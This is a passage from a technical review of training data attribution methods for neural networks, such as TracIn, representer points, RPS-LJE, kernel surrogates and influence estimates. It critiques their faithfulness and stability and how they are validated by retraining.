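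The ensemble also reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant during training. For a classifier, treating the logarithm of the softmax as part of the network makes them constant. The loss is then minus the network's output for the given label, so its derivative is always −1 for that label and 0 for every other class. The result is exact, but every example gets the same weight for its own label. The unfitted part of the label, which made RPS weights useful for finding suspect examples, is now in the kernel rather than the weights.

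Even a complete record of training doesn't uniquely determine each example's term in the sum. Bell and colleagues point out that a straight line is only one valid path between two saved states. Changing the parameters one at a time gives an equally exact sum, but it averages the test gradient over different points, so it can divide the same total differently among the examples. The differences shrink as the steps get smaller.

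### TracIn and its checkpoints

Few auditors have the parameters from every training step, but many runs save copies of them at regular intervals, called checkpoints, which TracIn uses. As Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, other influence methods estimate the effect of changing the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and analyzes the run itself.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* starts from an ideal case in which each training step uses one example. The influence of training example z on test example z′ is the total drop in the loss on z′ over the steps that used z. These influences add up exactly to the drop in that loss over all of training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares this with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path to divide a model's output among its input features.

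The ideal version would require the auditor to choose the test example before training began. It also has no obvious way to divide a drop in loss among the members of a batch. A first-order approximation solves the batch problem by replacing the drop in loss with a product of gradients, which splits naturally into one part per example. The practical version, TracInCP, then evaluates this product only at the k checkpoints:

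$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\, \nabla L(\theta_j, z) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z')$$

Here η_j is the step size used in training leading up to checkpoint j. For a single output, each loss gradient is a loss derivative times an output gradient, so each dot product is the tangent kernel times the loss derivatives for the training and test examples. TracInCP is therefore a coarse version of Domingos's sum, applied to the loss.

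The first-order approximation works well for single steps. On a small MNIST network, its estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Skipping steps introduces more error, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoint also matters. A checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off.

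In an audit, a high TracInCP score is not evidence that the network trained on an example, and the same is true of scores from a refit of the last layer. The TracIn paper notes that the formula also gives a score to an example that was never in the training set, which estimates what the example would have done if training had used it at those checkpoints. To save computation, the paper's tests on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used gradients from the last layer only. Those scores reflect earlier stages of training but omit the updates to the lower layers, which were the reason for looking beyond RPS.

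### A ledger of updates

Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and uses it directly for prediction. In his talk *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he concludes from his identity that deep networks are "just kernel machines with a particular kernel" and that their weights are a superposition of the training examples. The superposition claim is fair if it means that the change in the parameters is a sum of updates, one set per example. But the rest suggests that a trained network compares each new input with memorised examples, which would be stored use.

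A one-parameter model shows why the identity doesn't support this. As before, the model outputs wx, and the two training examples, A and B, are identical, each with input 1 and target 1. This time there is no penalty, w starts at 0, and training takes one step on A and then one on B. Each step closes half the remaining gap to the target, so the step on A moves w from 0 to 0.5 and the step on B moves it to 0.75. In the exact sum for a test input of 1, A's contribution is 0.5 and B's is 0.25.

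If training had visited B first, w would still have ended at 0.75, but B would have been credited with 0.5 and A with 0.25. The two finished models are identical, so no fact about how the model computes its output can favour one sum over the other. The sum describes the parameter updates made during the training run, and the model contains only the final parameter values.

The entries also don't give the removal effects. Crossing out A's entry leaves 0.25, but training without A gives 0.5, because B then starts from w = 0 and moves the model twice as far. The removal effect is 0.25 for both A and B. Each entry depends on parameters shaped by earlier examples, so removing an example changes the entries that come after it.

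In a deep network, these indirect effects include the learning of features. Suppose that early photographs of tigers teach a network to detect stripes, and that later photographs of zebras raise the "zebra" logit by using the stripe detector. The decomposition credits this later increase to the zebra photographs. It credits the tiger photographs only with the immediate effect of their own updates on the "zebra" logit, which may have been a decrease.

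Bell and colleagues also examined which training examples contribute to predictions in their three-class network. The kernel values didn't follow the distance between training and test points, and the examples with somewhat too much weight were mostly near the boundaries between classes. Bell and colleagues conclude that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation, built from a wide range of data. This doesn't look much like matching a new input to its closest remembered examples, though results from one small artificial dataset can't establish whether the same is true of large networks.

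The best reply on Domingos's behalf is that removing an example and retraining is the wrong way to test his decomposition. The decomposition measures what each example contributed during the actual training run, and these contributions add up to the whole change in the output. When the training set contains near copies of an example, retraining without it can hide its real contribution, and the TracIn paper uses this as an argument against influence functions.

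This is a good reason to keep ledgers, and it supports a claim such as "updates from these four images lowered the antelope logit more than any others did." It doesn't support the claim about memorised examples, since the network doesn't use its update history to compute an output. Ledger entries are also an awkward basis for paying data suppliers, because the supplier of A would earn twice as much as the supplier of B just for going first. TracInCP avoids that particular problem by evaluating both copies at the same checkpoints, which gives them equal scores.

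### How large the errors are

A ledger can be turned into an estimate of removal by following each update through the rest of training. In the two-example model, the later step on B halves any earlier change in w, so A's update of 0.5 has shrunk to 0.25 by the end, which is exactly its removal effect. For a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the same idea gives an estimate of how much the loss on z′ would rise if training had left z out of step s:

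$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(\theta_T, z')^{\top} \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(\theta_s, z)$$

H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the batch at step t. The product in brackets carries the update through the later steps, and TracIn lacks this factor. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the accuracy of this estimate, called SGD-influence. To get the true values, they left one example out of one step, replayed the rest of the run with the same batches, and measured the change in loss.

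They sort the errors into three kinds. *Config-level* errors arise when the formula doesn't match how training was done, for instance in its batches, learning rates or optimiser. *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations, mainly the assumption that small changes to the parameters have proportional effects. *System-level* errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat a calculation identically, and were comparatively small.

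The largest configuration-level error comes from the optimiser. The formula assumes SGD, but most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares and uses both to set each parameter's step. Leaving out an example changes both averages, and therefore later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a corrected estimate, AdamW-influence, that tracks the averages as well as the parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

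| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
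| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helps everywhere, but the percentage gains can mislead. The convolutional network's correlation rises by 500 percent at the highest learning rate but is still only 0.09. The good results on MNIST come at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is so low that the networks can hardly have learned much. Those runs lasted about 78 steps, and AdamW moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no parameter could move much more than 0.001.

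After the correction, most of the remaining error comes from the assumption of proportional effects. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example's use and the end of training. AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST when the examples were used in the last few steps, but it did much worse for examples used early. This is a problem for auditors because early examples have the most opportunity to shape the features that later ones build on.

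Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, the size of each example's error. On the two MNIST networks, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an auditor could use it to flag the least reliable scores. Their other remedy is to look only a few training steps ahead. This works well for choosing training data during a run, but it is less useful for auditing a finished model because the auditor needs to know how an example affected the final parameters.

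These experiments are easier than a real audit. The largest model has about a billion parameters, and its run used only 512 training examples. The true values come from leaving an example out of a single step. In the MNIST and Llama runs, which went through the data once, that amounts to removing the example from that particular run. GPT-2 went through its data three times, so the example remained in the other two passes. An auditor can use AdamW-influence only if whoever trained the network kept the batch order and enough of the parameters and optimiser averages to replay the run.

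## Whether the sum matches the network and names stable examples

An exact derivation guarantees only that the sum matches the model it was derived from. An auditor who refits the last layer, or fits some other surrogate (a simpler model meant to imitate the network), has to measure how closely its outputs match the original network's. Even if they match closely, the training examples identified using the surrogate might change under other reasonable settings.

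### Why a correlation near 1 can mislead

Yeh and colleagues tested the refit version of RPS on a pretrained VGG-16 network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. With λ = 0.001, the procedure took under a minute. They compared the softmax probabilities from the sum with the network's own and found a Pearson correlation of almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or close to 1 in both models.

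Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* that such clusters give any two accurate classifiers a high Pearson correlation. Suppose two models output only 0 or 1, each classify 99 percent of inputs correctly on a task with two equally common classes, and make their errors independently. Their correlation is 0.96, although they have nothing in common except usually being right. The refit is probably close to VGG-16, since it uses the same features and learns from the network's outputs, but this test can't show how close.

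Engel and colleagues also reject test accuracy as a measure of agreement. Two models that are each right on 93 percent of images could be wrong on entirely different images, and would then disagree on 14 percent of all images.

They use Kendall's rank correlation instead. This is the number of pairs of test inputs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.78 means the models order 89 percent of pairs alike. Two accurate but independent models on a two-class task score about 0.5, because half of all pairs have one input from each class and both models order those correctly, while their orderings of the remaining pairs agree only by chance.

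A high Kendall rank correlation is weaker than output agreement because it measures only order. Two models can score 1 and still give different probabilities for every input. A score of 1 does mean that some one-to-one curve converts one model's outputs into the other's. Engel and colleagues fitted such curves, and many were S-shaped. When the conversion is curved, the examples' terms add up to the surrogate's logit but not to the network's.

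### A surrogate built on gradients from every layer

Engel and colleagues' surrogate computes the score for class c as

$$s_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ic}\,K(x, x_i) + b_c$$

and credits training example i with its own term plus an equal share of the constant, b_c/n. For K they use a version of the tangent kernel, computed at the network's final parameters only. The full tangent kernel compares every class's gradient at one input with every class's gradient at the other. For 50,000 images and ten classes, that makes a table with 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns. The *trace tangent kernel* keeps only the comparisons within a class and adds them up:

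$$K(x, x') = \frac{\sum_c \nabla z_c(x) \cdot \nabla z_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert\nabla z_c(x)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert\nabla z_c(x')\rVert^2}}$$

Here ∇z_c(x) is the gradient of the logit for class c with respect to all the parameters. Each pair of images now has one number, which cuts the table to a hundredth of its size. The denominator turns the result into a cosine, so an image with unusually large gradients can't dominate the sum.

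The kernel is still slow to compute, taking 389 hours on one graphics processor for ResNet18, a common image network. Projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions cut this to about an hour.

Engel and colleagues fit the weights a_ic to the dataset's labels rather than to the network's outputs, using the same kind of loss that was used to train the network. The network therefore affects the surrogate only through the similarities. They tested eight combinations of network and data, including small networks on pairs of classes from three image collections, larger networks on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT-base on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. Outside these eight, a network they had trained on poisoned data had a lower correlation of 0.64 on clean test images.

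Whether 0.70 is a good score depends on the task. For two-class tasks, if the comparison uses the probability of one fixed class, the baseline is 0.5, which two independent models would score. A convolutional network on two CIFAR classes scored 0.711, which would then mean a correlation of only about 0.42 among images of the same class. With ten classes and the probability of the correct one, the two clusters disappear and 0.70 is more impressive. Even then, the correlation between two separately trained networks would be a useful control, because networks trained on the same labels tend to do worse on the same images.

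A decomposition that agrees with its network on ordinary inputs may not agree with it on unusual ones. Engel and colleagues trained networks to tell sevens from ones and built support vector machines from the networks' tangent kernels. When they changed the pixels slightly to cause mistakes, the support vector machines failed much more easily than the networks did. An auditor investigating manipulated inputs should therefore measure agreement on such inputs.

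### The best kernel depends on the measure

Rank correlation uses one number per input, so it may not show whether two models make the same mistakes. Engel and colleagues therefore also use the *misclassification coincidence rate*, which is the number of inputs that both models assign to the same wrong class divided by the number that at least one of them gets wrong. A rate of 1 means the two models make identical mistakes.

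The table compares several kernels on both measures. The last column gives the rank correlation for ResNet18 when the surrogate learns from the network's outputs instead of the labels.

| Kernel | ResNet18, rank correlation | ResNet18, shared mistakes | BERT-base, rank correlation | BERT-base, shared mistakes | ResNet18, fitted to outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace tangent kernel | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
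| Trace tangent kernel, projected | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Gradient of the summed logits, projected | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Features from many layers | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Last-layer features | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The trace kernel has the highest rank correlation on both networks. On BERT-base, however, last-layer features share the most mistakes with the network, and the trace kernel shares far fewer. Engel and colleagues admit that this second measure makes the choice of kernel less clear. An auditor who wants to explain errors should give shared mistakes more weight than rank correlation, because a surrogate can't explain the network's answer if it gives a different one.

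Even a coincidence rate of 0.75 leaves a noticeable shortfall. ResNet18 misclassifies about 690 of the 10,000 test images, and its trace-kernel surrogate misclassifies about 720. At that rate, the two share at most about 605 mistakes, so the surrogate gives a different answer from the network on at least about 85 of the network's errors, or roughly one in eight.

Last-layer features reach only 0.63, even though a network's logits are an exact linear function of them. One likely reason is that Engel and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one, which discards the length of f(x), and the logits depend on that length. RPS keeps the lengths, so the 0.63 is not a measurement of RPS.

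In the last column, where the surrogate is trained to copy the network's outputs, the trace kernel's correlation on ResNet18 falls from 0.776 to 0.44, and the order of the kernels is almost reversed. This is harder to explain, because copying the outputs should bring the surrogate closer to the network. On BERT-base every correlation falls, but the trace kernel's is still the highest. Engel and colleagues suggest that fitting to the labels works better because the surrogate and the network then solve the same problem. The trace kernel's advantage on ResNet18 therefore appears only when the surrogate's weights are fitted to the labels.

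### Credit spread over thousands of images

After accepting the trace kernel as a good match, Engel and colleagues examined how it divides a logit among the training images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. For every test image they plotted, the average credit of each class's images fell within the interquartile range of those images' credits. If a few images had supplied most of the total, they would have pulled the average out of that range.

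Suppose 5,000 dog photographs contribute to a "dog" logit of about 10. Five of them contribute 0.01 each, and the rest contribute 0.002 each. The top five stand out clearly in a ranking, but they supply only about half a percent of the logit. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing the top images without the whole distribution is potentially misleading.

Some errors can't be explained by the top examples alone. ResNet18 classified an inflatable boat as a frog. In the trace-kernel sum, cat images contributed more than images of any other class, but images from other classes lowered the "cat" logit so much that the "frog" logit was highest. An auditor who looked only at the top frog images would not see why the surrogate predicted "frog".

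The kernel partly causes the spread. Engel and colleagues believe the cosine scaling is responsible, since the middle half of the images lie much closer together without it. The choice of surrogate matters even more. The support vector machine in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* gives short lists of examples by design, because people find it hard to interpret similar scores on very many examples.

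### Lists that change with λ but not with the test image

RPS has the opposite problem, because a few training images can dominate its lists. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, applied the refit version to a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images and varied λ. The table gives the ID numbers of the top three training images for one test image.

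| λ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

No image appears in all four lists, and the first list shares nothing with the other three. Sui and colleagues then kept λ fixed and explained four test images that the network had put in the same class. All four had the same top three examples, images 1499, 3291 and 3749, in that order. Two quite different positive film reviews also shared their top three. An auditor who asks why the network misclassified one photograph would get the same examples as for any other photograph in the predicted class.

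Sui and colleagues trace this to the formula for a term, α_i f_iᵀ f(x), which depends on the test input only through f(x). Test images in the same class have similar features, so f(x) changes little between them, while α_i f_i, which comes from the example's loss gradient, varies a lot between training images. If one training image has a weight of 0.8 and another has a weight of 0.4, the second can outrank the first only for a test image that is more than twice as similar to it as to the first, which rarely happens within a class.

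Engel and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of the similarities. A network trained to convergence tends to map all images of a class to nearly the same last-layer features, a phenomenon called neural collapse. They therefore expect a test image's last-layer features to be similar to those of every training image in its predicted class. When these similarities are nearly equal, the ranking of the training images depends mainly on their weights. In the label-trained version, the images that the model fits worst have the largest weights. This makes representer weights useful for checking labels but poor for explaining single predictions.

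λ changes the order because each refit weight is proportional to the gap between the two models' probabilities. A very large λ pushes the refit model's last layer towards zero, so that it gives every class almost the same probability. All images that the network classifies confidently then have similar weights, and similarity decides the order. With a small λ, the refit matches most outputs closely, and the few images it matches worst have the largest weights.

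*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), which proposes a rival method, provides independent evidence for this. It tested RPS on scoring whole sources of data, with λ = 0.003. RPS did better than the rival method on the EMNIST image collection but worse on ImageNet, and it failed on the CIFAR-10 datasets. The paper calls λ "crucial to the result" and notes that a small λ tends to favour an example's overall importance over its similarity to the test input.

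Yeh and colleagues recommend a small λ because it brings the refit model closer to the original network. But a small λ also makes the list of examples less specific to the prediction the auditor wants to explain.

### A remedy that keeps the original last layer

Sui and colleagues' alternative, RPS-LJE (for "local Jacobian expansion"), needs no penalty. It starts from the network's own last layer W and takes one optimiser step in the direction that raises the loss, which gives a nearby matrix W*. If W is at a stationary point, a first-order expansion of the gradient around W* leads back to W:

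$$W \approx W^* - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(W^*)$$

Here ∇L_i(W*) is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the last layer, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, both taken at W*. To get one term per example, Sui and colleagues divide W* equally among the n examples. They write the resulting weight as

$$\alpha_i = \frac{W^*}{n\,f_i} - \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} g_i$$

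and multiply it by the usual similarity f_iᵀ f(x). Dividing by a vector isn't a standard operation, and neither is moving H⁻¹ past the features in this way, but the intended result is clear from the expansion:

$$z(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{1}{n}\,W^* f(x) - \frac{1}{n}\left(H^{-1}\nabla L_i(W^*)\right) f(x)\right]$$

Neither fault appears in Sui and colleagues' demonstrations of RPS-LJE. The four test images that shared a list under RPS get four different lists, and the top three examples for a test image stay the same when the size of the step to W* varies by a factor of 20. RPS-LJE also finds slightly more planted label errors.

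The first part of each term, W*f(x)/n, is the same for every training example because, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, it depends only on the test input. The second part alone therefore determines the ranking.

The earlier model with three examples (features 1, 2 and 2; labels 1, 2 and a wrong −2) shows how the output splits between the two parts. Without a penalty, the best weight is 1/9, or about 0.111. Here W* is set to 0.1, and the test input has feature 1.

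| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mislabeled example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of W* | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Second part | 0.100 | 0.400 | −0.489 | 0.011 |
| RPS-LJE term | 0.133 | 0.433 | −0.456 | 0.111 |
| Effect of removal | 0.111 | 0.711 | −0.889 | −0.067 |

The terms add up to the model's output, but nine-tenths of the total comes from the equal shares. If W* were even closer to W, the second parts would add up to almost zero. An auditor could then replace them with any other numbers that nearly cancel, and the sum would match the network just as well. So agreement with the logit doesn't support the ranking.

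The second part is useful instead because it has the same signs and order as the removal effects in this model. They match because the second part is nearly an influence function. Sui and colleagues point out two differences: an influence function also multiplies by the loss derivative of the test example, and it takes its derivatives at W, while RPS-LJE takes them at W*. For a model with one output, the first difference rescales all the scores for a test input by the same factor, so it either keeps their order or reverses it.

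RPS-LJE is better understood as a last-layer influence estimate written as a sum than as a repaired version of RPS. The examples in the RPS-LJE paper fit this reading. For each of three test images, the paper shows the four strongest training images for the prediction and the four strongest against it, which gives 24 selections per method. RPS-LJE and influence functions have 22 of these selections in common, each in the same group, while RPS-LJE and RPS have none in common.

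It may also bring back the kind of setting it was meant to remove. Inverting H requires the loss to be strictly convex in the last layer, and an ordinary softmax loss isn't, because adding the same vector to every row of W changes no probability. Sui and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small damping term to H, as users of influence functions do, but the auditor then has to choose the size of that term.

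The claim that the new lists suit their test inputs better rests mostly on inspection. For a positive film review that begins "This movie", RPS-LJE returned three positive reviews that also begin with "This". Sui and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to treat that opening as a sign of approval. An auditor could easily check this by replacing the first word and seeing whether the prediction changes.

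### Other settings, and other training runs

Influence functions are sensitive to the damping term. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn and two related gradient methods, TRAK and LoGra, but did not test RPS. They used a small network on MNIST, a ResNet on two CIFAR classes, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They retrained each model on 50 random subsets of its data and predicted each retrained model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. They measured quality by the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

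Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of one version of influence functions. The best settings also differed between tasks, so an auditor can't simply copy them from a published experiment. For example, computing scores from the network after five passes through the data worked best on MNIST but badly on CIFAR. Settings also interact. TRAK seemed to get worse when it kept more gradient directions, but Wang and colleagues found that it improved once they also increased the damping.

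The usual way to tune a setting is to try several values and keep the best. In data attribution, scoring each value depends on retraining and can take hundreds or thousands of retrained models. Few auditors have the computing power for this, and any who do have less need of an estimate.

Wang and colleagues therefore offer a rule for choosing the damping λ without retraining. It uses the gradient g of the output for a test example and the matrix F, which averages the products of each training gradient with itself:

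$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}, \qquad t_k = g^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g$$

The ratio ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the rule is to choose the λ that brings its average over a set of test examples closest to 0.5. In six experiments, this generally gave much better scores than no damping, and often nearly the best possible. The theory behind the rule covers only damping in influence functions. The rule might also work for the damping in RPS-LJE, but it doesn't help choose the penalty in RPS, because that penalty changes the model and not just the estimate.

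Even with every setting fixed, a second training run can change the list of examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict how a dataset shapes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They identify examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. An auditor with only one trained network cannot detect this effect.

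Studies differ on how unstable the rankings are. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) is the most worrying for auditors who check labels. Its experiment ranked the images in small datasets by self-influence in 50 versions of a network, and the share of wrong labels near the top varied widely between versions. Bouadi and colleagues measured how stable the ranking of their artificial training tasks was across seeds and checkpoints. Influence functions scored 0.85, TracIn 0.80 and similarity of internal representations 0.70. They note that small changes in the estimates can reorder tasks that are partly interchangeable. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised every score by only 0.02 to 0.06.

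By contrast, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training samples responsible for particular components of language models, reports that its rankings are highly consistent across random seeds. Stability also depends on the method. Over three training runs, the scores of *f-INE* varied 64 percent less, relative to their average size, than those of LESS, a method for selecting training data. None of these studies tested RPS, so its stability across training runs remains unknown. Auditors who can train the model several times should check which examples keep appearing.

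Stability is also limited as evidence. Bouadi and colleagues point out that influence functions and TracIn can each be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks matter. The lists that RPS gave for four different test images were perfectly stable, but they were criticized for being identical.

### Equal agreement, different examples

On ResNet18, the trace kernel and the kernel built from many layers' features match the network almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.776 and 0.768. Engel and colleagues compared the training images most similar to a photograph of a puppy on a pink background under each kernel. Under the trace kernel, many were dogs looking at the camera, while under the other, many were images with pink in them. These lists leave out the fitted weights, so they don't fully explain either surrogate. But an auditor who suspected that the network relied on backgrounds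 would find support in the second list and little in the first, and would have almost no reason to prefer either kernel based on the rank correlations.

Changing λ within a single method can also change the top examples, probably even when the refits match the network well. Yeh and colleagues found a correlation of almost 1 at λ = 0.001, and a smaller λ should bring the refit closer still. Sui and colleagues used a different network, but their two smallest values, 0.0001 and 0.00001, are both below 0.001, so both refits probably matched it well. The top-three lists from those two refits had no image in common.

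Even perfect agreement between the sum and the network wouldn't show that the named examples are stable, because many different sets of weights on the training photographs give the same last layer. With 512 features per image, any 512 training photographs with linearly independent features could produce the whole sum.

Poor agreement with the network is a good reason to reject a sum, because the sum then describes a different model. Even when the two agree well, the test supports only the total, because it doesn't check how the total is divided among the training examples. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that a surrogate reaches its outputs the way the network does. To choose between two sums that match the network equally well, an auditor has to change the training data, retrain the network and see which sum predicts the result.

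## Removing the named examples and retraining

Retraining directly tests the removal effect, which is the change caused by retraining without certain examples. An auditor deletes the examples a decomposition identifies, trains a new network on the rest and compares its outputs with the original network's. She doesn't have to assume a convex loss, a stationary point or a particular kernel. But each test requires at least one training run, and two runs differ even on identical data. If the outputs don't change, the deleted examples may have been irrelevant, or similar examples may have taken their place.

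### Two ways to score a list

*Case deletion* removes a group of examples at once. In the version that Tsai and colleagues use, the group consists of the k training examples with the most negative scores for a test input x:

$$\text{DEL}(x, k) = f_{-k}(x) - f(x)$$

Here f(x) is the original network's prediction score for x, and f₋ₖ(x) is the score after retraining without the k named examples. If those examples lowered the score, f₋ₖ(x) − f(x) should be positive. It also has to exceed the change from removing k random examples.

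Case deletion tests only the top of a list. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests the whole list. An auditor draws m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training set, often half of it each, and retrains the network on every one. For each subset she predicts the output at x by adding up the attribution scores φ(i → x) of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs, averaged over test inputs:

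$$\text{LDS}(x) = \text{rank corr}\left(\{f_{S_j}(x)\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \phi(i \to x)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

One set of retrained networks can serve every test input and every attribution method, whereas case deletion needs new training runs for each list.

Adding up the scores assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. LDS measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a method can get the sizes wrong and still get a high LDS. In the earlier three-example model, the RPS terms correctly order the outputs of all three two-example training sets, although they predict 1.53 where retraining gives 0.71. A high LDS therefore supports a ranking, but not the amounts in a payment scheme.

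### How much of the difference is noise

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much noise training randomness adds to such tests. They trained 40 ResNet-9s on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. For the median test image, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance from changing the half. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Both language models started every run from the same pretrained parameters, which probably explains much of the difference.

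This noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If the noise ratio is r and the auditor averages R runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation becomes

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + r/R}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the measured correlation is 48 percent of the true correlation with one run per subset and 77 percent with five. Noise shrinks the correlation by the same proportion for every attribution method, so it doesn't favour any of them, but it makes a weak method hard to tell from a useless one. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

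The effect of removing a single example is much harder to measure than the effect of removing half the training set. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the LDS drops sharply when each subset leaves out just one example. A rough calculation from the CIFAR-10 figures shows why. If the effects of 50,000 images added up, the variance between random halves would be 12,500 times the average squared effect of one image. The noise variance would then be about 43,000 times that squared effect, so it would take about 43,000 runs to reduce the noise to the size of a typical image's effect. An image with twenty times the typical effect would need about 107 runs. Retraining can thus confirm that an unusually important image matters, but ranking ordinary images would take too many runs to be practical.

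Removing a single training example can have a predictable effect on a network's outputs, but detecting it may require averaging over repeated training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed single examples from a small network's training data, retrained it, and compared its outputs with predictions from a method that follows the course of training. With few runs, the distributions of outputs were almost the same whichever example was removed, and the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. The correlation rose as they averaged over more runs, even though they chose the random seeds independently for runs with and without the removed example.

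Some studies avoid retraining by training the finished network a little longer without the example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* warns that this may measure the effect of the extra steps, especially if the network had not converged. This method also leaves in place whatever effect the example already had on the features.

### Removing the nearest neighbours

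A representer value includes a similarity in last-layer features. Some auditors use only that similarity and explain a prediction by showing the training images nearest to the test image. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) first checked how often the single nearest training image has the label that the network predicts, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. On MNIST, the labels agreed for 96.2 percent of images with first-layer features and 99.8 percent with last-layer features. On CIFAR-10, agreement rose from 32.8 to 88.1 percent.

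They then took 500 test images, removed each one's k nearest last-layer neighbours from the training set, and retrained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 results are below.

| Neighbours removed | Predictions that changed | Average change in loss | Test images whose loss did not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | −0.407 | 30.2% |
| 5 | 23.2% | −0.446 | 30.6% |
| 10 | 22.8% | −0.342 | 31.2% |
| 15 | 23.4% | −0.075 | 32.8% |
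| 20 | 19.5% | −0.526 | 30.3% |

Removing twenty images has no more effect than removing one, which appears to change a fifth of all predictions. The average loss also goes down, whereas removing the training images that most resemble a test image should, if anything, make the network worse on that image.

Most of these changes more likely come from ordinary variation between training runs than from removing the neighbours. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained on identical data also disagree on some images, and if the original network happened to have higher losses than most retrained ones, every average in the table would be negative. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they retrained with nothing removed, so the effect of removal can't be separated from this variation. They suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to replace the missing ones. That would explain the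 lack of a trend, but it makes a 21 percent change from removing one image even harder to believe. On MNIST, where networks make few mistakes, at most 1 percent of predictions changed.

Removing the examples ranked highest by influence functions changed between 19 and 23 percent of CIFAR-10 predictions, about as many as removing neighbours. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. To save computation, Yadav and Chaudhuri used only 100 test images, searched a random 1,000 training images for influential ones and froze every layer except the last. The 1,000 probably didn't include the most influential images in the full dataset. Two such different lists would probably also give similar results if training noise caused most of the changes.

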